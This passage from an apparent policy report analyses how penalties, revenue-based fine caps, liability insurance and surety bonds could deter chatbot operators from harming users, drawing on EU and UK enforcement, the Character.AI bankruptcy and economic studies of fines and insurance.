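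The transparency duty is the closest European match to the American disclosure rules. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that it has applied since 2 August 2026. The list of banned practices could also cover a companion chatbot that exploits a child's loneliness, but only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Since 2 December, the 2026 amendments have banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can break that ban unintentionally if such output is foreseeable and its safeguards are inadequate. The AI Act contains no general duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, which is the core of several American laws. Its stricter rules for "high-risk" systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit.

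When one company develops both the model and the chatbot, the EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for enforcing the act against it. The office can fine the company for breaking any provision that applies to it. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to obey an order. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day. But a company under investigation can offer binding commitments, and if the office accepts them, it can close the case without a fine. As with a right to cure, a company that expects this outcome has less reason to act early.

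Britain's law has the highest percentage but doesn't cover many chatbots. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) explains that it covers them only if they publish pornography or let users interact with each other or search the internet. Early in 2026 Ofcom continued to investigate the social network X but decided against investigating xAI, which provides the standalone Grok chatbot app, according to the research centre CREATe. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, should bring chatbots under the illegal-content rules, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports. Ministers would do this through secondary legislation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

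The GDPR applies to almost any chatbot with European users, but it governs personal data, not what the chatbot says. Regulators can use it to penalise an operator for letting children sign up and processing their messages unlawfully, although it has no rule against the chatbot flirting with those children.

### Reasons to scale

A fixed maximum penalty shrinks relative to revenue as a company grows. A $500,000 cap is 5% of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $10 billion. A 3% maximum would be $300,000 for the first company and $300 million for the second. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue in the first half of 2026 alone would be $489 million, almost a thousand times Idaho's $500,000 cap.

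Turnover is also a rough guide to how much harm a chatbot could do. An app with four times as many subscribers at the same price has four times the turnover and about four times as many conversations that could go wrong. Turnover is also available from a company's accounts before the regulator knows how often the chatbot fails.

Penalties set as a percentage of revenue also keep up with inflation. In *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, Kaila (2026) notes that Finland tied fines to income in 1921 both for this reason and to make them fairer between rich and poor offenders.

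### Where turnover misleads

A company's turnover doesn't measure the harm it does or what it gains from breaking the law. A supermarket chain with €50 billion in turnover can be fined up to €1.5 billion for forgetting to label its customer-service chatbot as AI. A companion app with €20 million in turnover that hides the same fact from lonely teenagers for months can be fined at most €600,000 if it counts as a small enterprise.

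A fine set as a percentage of revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. Suppose two operators each gain $2 million a year by refusing a package of safety measures. One has $20 million in revenue, and the other has $100 million but makes only $4 million in profit. If a fine of 5% of revenue is certain, the first operator pays $1 million and still gains $1 million by refusing the measures, so the fine doesn't deter it. The second would owe $5 million, more than its entire profit.

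A maximum penalty based on revenue can be too low for young companies, many of which attract millions of users before they charge anyone. For an operator with five million users and €2 million in turnover, a 3% maximum is €60,000, or just over a cent per user. A percentage may also be too low for an operator with moderate sales. Even if enforcement is certain, the invented operator with 20,000 failures responds fully to a $1,000 penalty per failure only if its total penalty can reach $7.94 million. If its turnover is $40 million, 3% is $1.2 million and 10% is $4 million, so neither is enough. A fixed alternative of €15 million would be enough if the maximum were "whichever is higher", but the AI Act uses the lower amount for small companies.

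Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013) analysed these problems for cartels in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*. Competition authorities often base a cartel's fine on its sales in the affected market, and some cap the fine at a share of the company's total turnover. One result is that a fine based on sales can push prices above even the level a monopolist would choose. If the expected fine is a share t of revenue, the company keeps only (1 − t) of each sale but still pays its full cost c. It then sets its price as if its cost were

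c / (1 − t)

For example, a hypothetical chatbot company pays $10 a month to serve each subscriber and has 40,000 subscribers minus 1,000 for every dollar of its monthly price. Without a fine, its most profitable price is $25, which brings in 15,000 subscribers. With an expected fine of 20% of revenue, it sets its price as if each subscriber cost $12.50 to serve, so it charges $26.25 and keeps 13,750 subscribers. Its customers pay part of the penalty, and the higher price does not prevent failures for the subscribers who stay. A fine based on profit would leave the price at $25.

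This distortion is serious for cartels, whose fines can be a large share of affected sales over several years, but it matters much less for chatbots at present rates. If a company has a 10% chance of being fined 3% of revenue, its expected fine is 0.3% of revenue, and the same company would raise its price by about 1.5 cents.

Two further distortions are harder to dismiss. Fines based on sales weigh most on companies with low profit margins, as with the two operators above. Caps based on total turnover also favour specialists. A 10% cap limits the fine to €5 million for a chatbot company with €50 million in turnover, but to €100 million for an electronics group that runs an identical chatbot and has €1 billion in turnover. If the violation earns each company €20 million, only the specialist is sure to profit after paying the fine. Counting only revenue from the regulated service, as Britain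 usually does, would give both companies the same maximum fine, but the larger one could then treat it as a minor expense.

### Higher ceilings and marginal penalties

Raising the maximum fine gives an operator a reason to prevent another failure only if the fine imposed rises with the number or gravity of failures. In the next table, an operator with $200 million in turnover could cut its failures from 20,000 to 10,000, and the regulator is certain to act.

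| How the regulator sets the fine | Maximum | Fine for 20,000 failures | Fine for 10,000 failures | Saving from halving failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 3% | $6m | $6m | None |
| Always the maximum | 10% | $20m | $20m | None |
| $250 per failure | 3% | $5m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| $250 per failure | 10% | $5m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| $1,000 per failure | 3% | $6m | $6m | None |
| $1,000 per failure | 10% | $20m | $10m | $10m |

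Raising the maximum from 3% to 10% changes the saving only in the last pair, where the lower maximum had capped the fine. In the first pair, the fine more than triples, but a partial improvement still doesn't reduce it. An operator might still improve to make an investigation less likely.

The AI Office's daily payments create a marginal penalty for delay but not for failures. A firm owes more for each extra day it disobeys an order, but nothing for the days before the order, however many users its chatbot harmed during that time.

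### How regulators choose an amount

When setting a fine under the AI Act, authorities consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. They also consider the company's size and market share, its intent, any money it gained or saved, its cooperation and whether it reported the problem itself. Most of these factors move fines in the direction that deterrence theory recommends. But the act gives no formula, so an operator cannot work out how much 1,000 more failures would add to its fine.

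The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, sets more specific starting points in its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines* (2023). A regulator starts from up to 10% of the legal maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium and 20% to 100% for serious. It can reduce this amount for smaller companies, and then adjusts for aggravating and mitigating facts. For a company with €1 billion in turnover, whose maximum is €40 million, a medium breach starts at €4 million to €8 million and a serious one at €8 million or more. A higher maximum does strengthen the incentive here, because it widens the gap between the starting fines for medium and serious breaches.

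Ofcom's central aim in setting penalties is deterrence, according to Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA?* Only some of its fines vary with the provider's circumstances. It fined the message board 4chan, which has hundreds of thousands of British users a month, and the image host Im.ge, which has an estimated 855, a fixed £20,000 each. Both had failed to answer requests for information, a breach for which the number of users may matter less. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) reports that 8579 LLC received a larger fine than Kick, another pornography provider, because it ran several sites and had not yet complied. Ofcom added £1,000 for each day that one of the sites continued without proper age checks.

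Cooperation can greatly reduce a fine. Itai Tech, which blocked British users soon after the investigation began, paid £50,000 for missing age checks, while AVS Group received a £1 million fine for similar failings.

### Fines under privacy law

GDPR fines tend to fall well short of the maximum, even in the most prominent cases. In 2023, Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, then the largest GDPR fine, for unlawfully transferring personal data to the United States. The fine was about 1% of Meta's turnover for the previous year, compared with a maximum of 4%. A fine below the maximum need not be too small, since regulators reserve the maximum for the worst conduct. But a legislature that copies the 4% maximum should not expect operators to budget for fines that large.

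Companies responded to the GDPR at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology suppliers, many of which collect visitors' data. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the supplier market became more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share.

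Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinised most. The maximum fine, as a percentage of revenue, had not changed in those months, so it alone does not explain the pattern. A plausible explanation is that websites first expected strict enforcement and then relaxed where they saw little of it. However, the study measures the effect of the whole law and cannot isolate the effect of the fines.

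In the clearest case against a companion chatbot, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million in April 2025. It had ordered Luka in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data and had given them inadequate information. It also found that Luka had no working age checks in February 2023, although the company said the app was not for minors, and that the checks it introduced later had weaknesses.

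The maximum for such breaches is at least €20 million, so Luka paid no more than a quarter of it. Even so, the fine was about ten times Idaho's cap, and Luka was a fairly small company. The fine came 26 months after the order, which had already threatened Luka's Italian business, so Luka's changes in between cannot be a response to the fine itself. The breaches concerned data and age checks, so an operator with a lawful privacy notice and good age checks could avoid them all even if its chatbot encouraged adults to harm themselves.

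### Ofcom's first fines

Ofcom's online safety director told a parliamentary committee that by October 2026 the regulator had issued 31 fines to 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, worth just over £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*, letter). According to Antoniou, the largest as of February was the £1.35 million fine on 8579 LLC, which is 7.5% of the £18 million that Ofcom can fine even the smallest company. Ofcom had not yet fined any of the largest platforms, for which the 10% figure would matter.

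Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that £6.1 million of the fines up to June fell on nine companies that were based abroad or did not say where they were based. Only two of all the fined providers had paid, a combined £135,000, or about 2% of the total fines. A fine set as a percentage of worldwide turnover has little effect if the regulator cannot reach the company's assets.

Several providers nevertheless changed their conduct. The pornography site Xgroovy, which Ofcom (2026) fined £730,000, introduced age checks and then blocked British users. Another provider, First Time Videos, paid its £80,000 fine and blocked British users too, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* (2026). Blocking a country protects its children from the site but does not make the product safer. An AI operator might also block a country if the penalty there looked large compared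 with its revenue from that country, which is more likely when the law bases penalties on worldwide turnover.

Reed Smith reports that Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the children's duties began. Nine months is a short period, and Ofcom had mostly fined small adult sites rather than the platforms where children spend their time. It has begun to apply the law to AI firms, opening an investigation into Novi's companion chatbot over age checks for pornographic material.

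### Income-based speeding fines in Finland

Finnish speeding fines offer unusually precise evidence on whether people respond to penalties that grow with their means. Drivers who exceed the limit by up to 20 km/h pay a fixed fine of at most €200. Above that, the police multiply a number of "day-fines", which rises with speed, by an amount based on income. One day-fine is

(Y − 255)/60 − 3D

where Y is net monthly income in euros and D is the number of dependants. A driver with no dependants and €4,062 a month pays about €63 per day-fine. Just above the threshold, police usually impose 10 to 12 of them, so one extra kilometre per hour can raise the fine from €200 to as much as €761. There is no upper limit, and in 2019 the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen received a fine of about €120,000.

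In speed-camera data linked to tax records, Kaila found no sign that drivers slowed to just below the threshold, even among people with high incomes. Drivers who knew about the higher fines above it should often have done so. But drivers did respond after paying a fine. Those just above the threshold paid about €200 more on average than those just below it and were 15% less likely to reoffend in the next six months. High earners, who faced the biggest increases, accounted for the drop, while the estimate for the lowest-paid quarter was close to zero. After 12 months the effect was no longer statistically significant.

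Kaila argues that drivers do not understand the schedule, and that they learn something from an unexpectedly large fine but later forget it. An earlier study found that drivers in Germany, where the fines are simple and the same for everyone, do keep just below the thresholds. This suggests that a penalty has to be easy to predict to deter a first offence.

The lesson may not apply to companies. A driver chooses a speed in seconds, while a large operator has lawyers to read the penalty clause and months to act on it. A start-up without legal staff may respond more like the driver, especially when its maximum penalty depends on group structure, definitions of revenue and a list of ten factors.

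Kaila also calculates that a fixed increase of €215 at the threshold would prevent as much reoffending as the income-based one. However, the lowest-paid drivers would then face an increase four times as large as they do now. Payne and Kaila, in *Income-Based Fines*, find that the social cost of additional speeding falls with the driver's income, so they reject harm as a justification for charging the rich more. That justification is stronger for companies, because an operator with more turnover usually has more people talking to its chatbot, while a rich driver still drives one car.

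## Operators that cannot pay, and liability insurance

An operator is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the penalties or damages it may owe. If a court orders an operator with $2 million in assets to pay $20 million, the operator goes bankrupt and the other $18 million goes unpaid. When deciding how much to spend on safety, such an operator therefore treats a $20 million liability as a $2 million one. Its assets have the same effect as a statutory cap on its total liability.

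Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it might do takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. Suppose an operator has a 10% chance each year of a $20 million judgment, and a $500,000 safety package would cut that chance to 2%. The package reduces expected liability by $1.6 million, so an operator that could pay in full would buy it. An operator with $2 million in assets would save only $160,000, so it would not buy the package. It would need at least $6.25 million in assets for the package to be worth its price.

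A duty to take reasonable measures reduces the problem, as Shavell also found. An operator with $5 million will buy the package if doing so frees it from all liability.

Raising a penalty beyond what the operator has does nothing, so a state cannot keep raising penalties to make up for weak enforcement. If the chance of a case is 10% a year, an operator with $2 million faces an expected penalty of at most $200,000 a year. Even if enforcement is certain, the invented operator with 20,000 failures responds fully to a $1,000 penalty only if it has at least $7.94 million in assets within the state's reach. "Assets" should include the value of staying in business, since the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. A profitable start-up with no cash therefore has something to lose, but one that has never made a profit may have very little.

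### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In September 2024 its two founders and dozens of employees left for Google in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Weeks later Megan Garcia sued the company, the founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too.

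Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). LegalReader reports that the state is seeking at least $2,000 per violation. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the company's two founders as defendants, which could matter a great deal if the company cannot pay.

Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that Garcia's case was settled and dismissed in October 2026, but Harrison Dupré dates the settlement to 2025. Neither gives the settlement amount.

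Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The court-approved notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a plan to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims. A family or a state with a claim against the company would then have to collect from the sale proceeds, because it could not pursue the buyer.

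Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the operator's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A Disney subsidiary bid another $20 million to license some of the operator's intellectual property and acquire certain of its legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

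The two bids come to about $52 million. If the company's 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors are spread evenly by population, about 28,000 are in Kentucky. A $2,000 penalty for each would total $56 million, so Kentucky alone could in theory claim more than the entire proceeds. In practice it would probably collect much less, because when an American company is liquidated, penalties that do not compensate for a loss rank behind ordinary creditors' claims. Chapter 11 does not impose that order automatically, but it guarantees an objecting creditor only what a liquidation would have paid, which for a penalty may be nothing.

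The states have mostly asked the bankruptcy court for protections rather than money. In an October notice, they warned that the company's limits on minors' use were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office. They also set nine conditions for handling user data, none of which appeared in the company's 48-page draft sale contract, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

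Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale in November, objecting that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The records include risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. At the end of October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an independent privacy ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The official who oversees bankruptcy cases appointed one on 18 November.

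Character.AI replies that the buyer will run the platform rather than trade in data, and that the sale will exclude accounts of users under 18. Jones objects that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them, and notes that the Federal Trade Commission has made other companies destroy models built on improperly collected data. A failing operator's chat archive is one of the few things it can sell, so its creditors, who may include injured families, gain from a sale that puts other users' privacy at risk.

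Liability contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but it was probably not the main cause. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) interprets the filings to mean that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The figures support that interpretation. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, which would not have covered that computing bill even without legal costs.

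The published accounts do not show what the company spent on lawyers and settlements, whether an insurer paid any of it, or whether the lawsuits deterred investors. The last gap may be the most important, because other AI companies also lose money and survive by raising more. The case is therefore poor evidence that liability destroys chatbot companies, but much better evidence that an operator with more than 20 million users may have almost nothing left by the time a state wins a judgment.

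The company still took some care when it was nearly insolvent. It ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025, when its computing costs alone were about $10 million a month. Shavell's model would not predict such a costly step from a company with so little to lose, unless its owners still hoped for a rescue that depended on its reputation.

### Liability that stops at a subsidiary

A rich company can make part of itself judgment-proof by putting a risky business in a subsidiary. Under limited liability, shareholders normally lose only what they invested, even when the sole shareholder is a parent company.

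*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) uses pollution from American industrial plants to test how limited liability affects safety. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay to clean up after its subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent pays only if it ran the polluting plant itself, or if a court has grounds to ignore the legal separation between the two companies. The ruling gave parents new protection in parts of the country where courts had been stricter, and changed little elsewhere.

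Akey and Appel found that toxic emissions from subsidiaries whose parents gained protection rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The plants were investing less in equipment to reduce pollution and did not seem to be producing more. The equivalent for a chatbot operator would be cutting back on classifiers and moderators.

The effect is moderate, partly because the subsidiaries themselves remained liable and the ruling affected only one kind of cost. A start-up with no parent company and no savings has a weaker incentive than any of these plants. For large AI companies, the finding supports the European approach of basing the maximum fine on the whole group's turnover, provided that the regulator can also collect from the group.

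### How insurance can restore the incentive

A liability insurer agrees to pay damages on the operator's behalf, up to a limit, in return for a premium. Because the insurer can pay $20 million, it takes the whole of a $20 million risk into account. If it charges a risk-based premium, which depends on the operator's precautions and record, it gives the operator a financial reason to reduce that risk, even though the operator could never have paid the judgment itself.

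The table uses the earlier example of an operator with $2 million in assets and a 10% chance of a $20 million judgment. A $500,000 package would reduce that chance to 2%. Premiums are assumed to equal expected claims, with nothing added for the insurer's costs or profit.

| Cover | Yearly premium and expected uninsured loss, without the package | With the package | Saving | Does the operator buy the package? |
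|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | No |
| $20m, risk-based premium | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 | Yes |
| $20m, flat premium | Same either way | Same either way | $0 | No |
| $1m, risk-based premium | $300,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 | No |
| $5m, risk-based premium | $700,000 | $140,000 | $560,000 | Yes |

In the second row, the operator pays $900,000 a year for the package and the premium together. If it cannot earn that much, it has to close or find a safer product. This is sensible when the product does more harm than good. But some useful products will also disappear if they benefit users in ways that bring in little revenue.

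Few operators in this position would buy full cover voluntarily. They would pay up to $2 million a year to protect $2 million of assets, and most of the benefit would go to the people they might injure. This is the main argument for making cover compulsory.

Besides adjusting the premium, an insurer can require age checks and a tested crisis response as conditions of cover. It can inspect the operator's logs, or pay testers to pose as distressed teenagers before it renews the policy, and it can refuse to insure an operator that fails. It can do all of this even if no user complains and no attorney general has the staff to investigate. Insurance may therefore help most with the failures that are hardest to detect, provided that the insurer has a reason to look for them.

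Exclusions, which list what a policy does not cover, are less reliable. An insurer might exclude sexual conversations with minors, hoping that the operator will prevent them if it has to pay for the harm itself. But an operator with no assets cannot pay, so the exclusion puts it back in the first row of the table and leaves the injured child with nobody to collect from. A law that makes insurance compulsory therefore also has to restrict exclusions.

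### How insurance can weaken it

An insured operator has less to lose from its own carelessness, a problem insurers call moral hazard. In the worst case, shown in the third row of the table, the operator has full cover at a flat premium and the package saves it nothing. Without insurance, the package would save it $160,000. Shavell warned that compulsory cover can reduce care for this reason if insurers cannot observe a firm's precautions.

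Drivers seem to respond this way. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory, and found that wider insurance led to more road deaths. Car insurers do charge more after an accident, but they cannot watch how somebody drives.

Charging riskier operators more for insurance can reduce accidents, as it did with leaking petrol tanks in Michigan. American owners of underground tanks must prove that they can pay for a clean-up, and many states set up public funds to help them, which charged everyone on similar terms. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for old or poorly protected tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin,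 Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared facilities in Michigan with others in a state that kept its fund. They found that the switch to private insurance cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years.

A tank's age and construction are easy to check, and insurers had records of thousands of leaks. A chatbot's risk is harder to price because developers update models every few months, so last year's claims may involve a product that no longer exists. Serious injuries are also rare, and confidential settlements hide their cost. Many operators use the same few underlying models, so one bad update could produce claims against all of them at once. An insurer that fears such a loss will keep its limits low, and the $1 million policy in the table shows that a low limit achieves little.

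### Damages and civil penalties

All of this applies to damages, which a company can usually insure against unless it meant to cause the harm. Courts and legislatures often forbid insurance against civil penalties, on the ground that a penalty should hurt the wrongdoer.

California's insurance code bars insurers from covering fines, penalties and restitution when public prosecutors sue under the state's main laws on unfair competition and false advertising. In Britain, financial firms may not insure against fines from their regulator. The law firm DLA Piper and the insurance broker Aon surveyed 30 European countries in 2018 and found only two, Finland and Norway, where insurance could clearly cover a fine for breaching the GDPR.

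Companies and insurers have fought over whether ordinary policies cover statutory damages. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a tanning salon's insurer had to defend the salon, under an ordinary liability policy, against a claim under the state's fingerprint law. Insurers responded by adding exclusions for such claims. Similarly, insurers could cover chatbot operators against $1,000 claims in Oregon or California at first, then exclude those claims once they become expensive.

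Compulsory liability insurance would therefore have the most effect in the states that allow private suits. In Idaho and Iowa, where only the attorney general can sue, it could help pay a claim for actual damages but might leave the $1,000 penalties uninsured. A ban on insuring penalties preserves their deterrent effect only for operators that can pay them.

A surety bond avoids this dilemma. The company that issues the bond, called a surety, promises to pay the state if the operator does not, and has the right to recover the money from the operator. The bond does not excuse the operator's carelessness, because the operator still owes the penalty, but the state gets paid even if the operator has failed. The surety also has a strong reason to check an applicant's record, because it bears the loss if the applicant goes bankrupt.

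### Bonds in the Texas oil fields

The best field test of such a requirement comes from oil and gas. When a well runs dry, its owner must plug it to stop oil and salt water from reaching the groundwater. Small producers sometimes went bankrupt before plugging their wells, and the state had to pay for the work. Texas had let many of them operate without a bond, in some cases for a small fee. In 2001 it passed a law that phased in bonds for nearly all producers. A producer could cover all of its wells with a bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

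In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower used the state's records of producers, wells and violations to compare how firms behaved before and after the bond requirement applied to them. Large firms served as a check, since they had always had enough assets to pay for their own wells and the bond should have made little difference to them.

About 5% of producers left the industry immediately, according to the 2014 working paper. They were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records than the firms that stayed. Among the smallest 80% of the remaining firms, oil production fell by about 4%. Larger firms with better records took over most of the wells that small firms gave up, so the state lost little output. The lost output came mainly from wells that were expensive to run. Small firms' environmental results, including those for groundwater, improved substantially.

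The bond worked partly by keeping some firms out and partly by changing how the remaining firms behaved. Both effects would be useful with chatbots, where a small company can reach millions of people by licensing a model. Fairly small bonds were enough, which is also encouraging. But every well eventually needs plugging. An engineer can estimate the cost, and an inspector can check that the work was done. A surety would find it much harder to estimate the chance that a chatbot will encourage a suicide. The Texas result therefore supports bonds for predictable penalties, such as those for missing notices or absent age checks, more strongly than for rare and disastrous harm.

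### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is a closer comparison because its insurers also began with little data on a fast-changing technology.

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, examined the policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. It found that some insurers charged small businesses a flat rate, while others based their prices on competitors' prices or their own guesses. Many formulas relied mainly on a company's revenue and industry, with a modest adjustment for its security, so a company that improved its defences might have seen little change in its premium.

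Ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment, caused insurers heavy losses around 2020. Insurers then raised prices and began to refuse applicants that lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This shows that insurers can enforce a standard across an industry fairly quickly, but they may wait until they have lost a lot of money.

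It is less clear whether insurers chose the right standards. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their later claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were five to six times less likely to suffer an incident, while multi-factor authentication helped noticeably only when a company used it everywhere. Careful companies differ from others in many ways, so the study does not prove that hardening caused the whole difference. Still, insurers need this kind of evidence before they can offer sensible discounts, and the industry took more than two decades to collect it.

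Insurance can also make it harder for firms to learn from failures. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that the lawyers who manage the response to a security breach discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a claimant might obtain the report. These lawyers are often chosen from an insurer's list. After a death linked to a chatbot, the operator's lawyers would have the same reason to discourage a written account of the cause.

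### Can insurers replace regulators?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often control risk better than a government agency. They point out that insurers make money by predicting losses accurately, see claims from thousands of companies, and lose customers if they impose pointless rules. American fire insurers helped create Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested the safety of electrical products since the 1890s. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that lower premiums, deductibles, inspections and advice can more than offset moral hazard, leaving an insured company safer than an uninsured one.

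Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers seldom do all this in practice. An insurer that pays for research into safer conduct cannot stop its rivals from copying the result. Inspections cost money and annoy customers, who can go to a competitor that asks fewer questions. An insurer can also stay profitable without reducing claims, by raising premiums when claims rise. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy insurance for company directors. They found that insurers adjusted prices somewhat for risk but did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered.

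The two sides disagree more about how often insurers profit from encouraging precautions than about what insurers could do to encourage them. Petrol tanks met the necessary conditions, because the precautions were visible and the losses frequent, but directors' misconduct did not. Missing disclosures and weak age checks in chatbots seem closer to the petrol tanks. An insurer can test for them in an afternoon, so it might reasonably offer a discount to operators that avoid them. Harmful conversations that run for months seem closer to directors' misconduct, and insurers may leave them to the courts.

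### The market for AI cover

Many operators may have had some cover without paying for it separately, since older liability policies rarely mentioned AI. Insurers have been moving to exclude it. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury as well as property damage, so it could apply to a death linked to a chatbot. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

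Even the largest operators struggle to buy enough insurance. In October 2025 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves. Self-insurance preserves a company's incentive to be careful, but a start-up cannot afford it.

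Specialist insurers have started to cover AI risks as general insurers withdraw. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when Armilla tested it and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay for resulting claims. The insurer therefore has a good reason to test the product before selling cover. However, such a policy does little for the victims of a chatbot that was unsafe from the start and did not get worse.

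The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, ties cover to AIUC-1, a standard it helped write. An operator must pass an audit and have its AI agents tested repeatedly for problems such as harmful output and data leaks. This resembles the Underwriters Laboratories model, but most buyers are businesses that need to reassure corporate customers, and a companion app that sells subscriptions to lonely people has no corporate customers asking for a certificate.

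None of the chatbot penalty clauses compared here comes with a requirement to hold insurance. Legislators have imposed or proposed similar requirements for other kinds of AI. California makes companies that test self-driving cars on public roads show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, along with strict liability of up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability and later withdrew the proposal.

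### Proposals for compulsory AI insurance

The most detailed proposals concern catastrophes. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that some AI disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, or would leave no courts to award damages. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become much worse, so that developers pay for the larger risk in advance. This works only if developers can pay those damages, so he also proposes compulsory insurance, with minimum coverage that rises with the system's danger. An insurer that doubted a developer's safety measures could then prevent a release by refusing coverage.

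*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as the precedent for AI liability. American reactor owners must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in the safety of every other reactor, and insurers employ engineers to inspect reactors. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable for the most serious accidents up to a limit, relieve everyone else of liability for those accidents, and require developers to carry insurance.

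In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government cover losses too large for private insurers. Developers would pay the government a fee based on how much risk they create. A panel of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate that risk under a scoring method that rewards honest answers.

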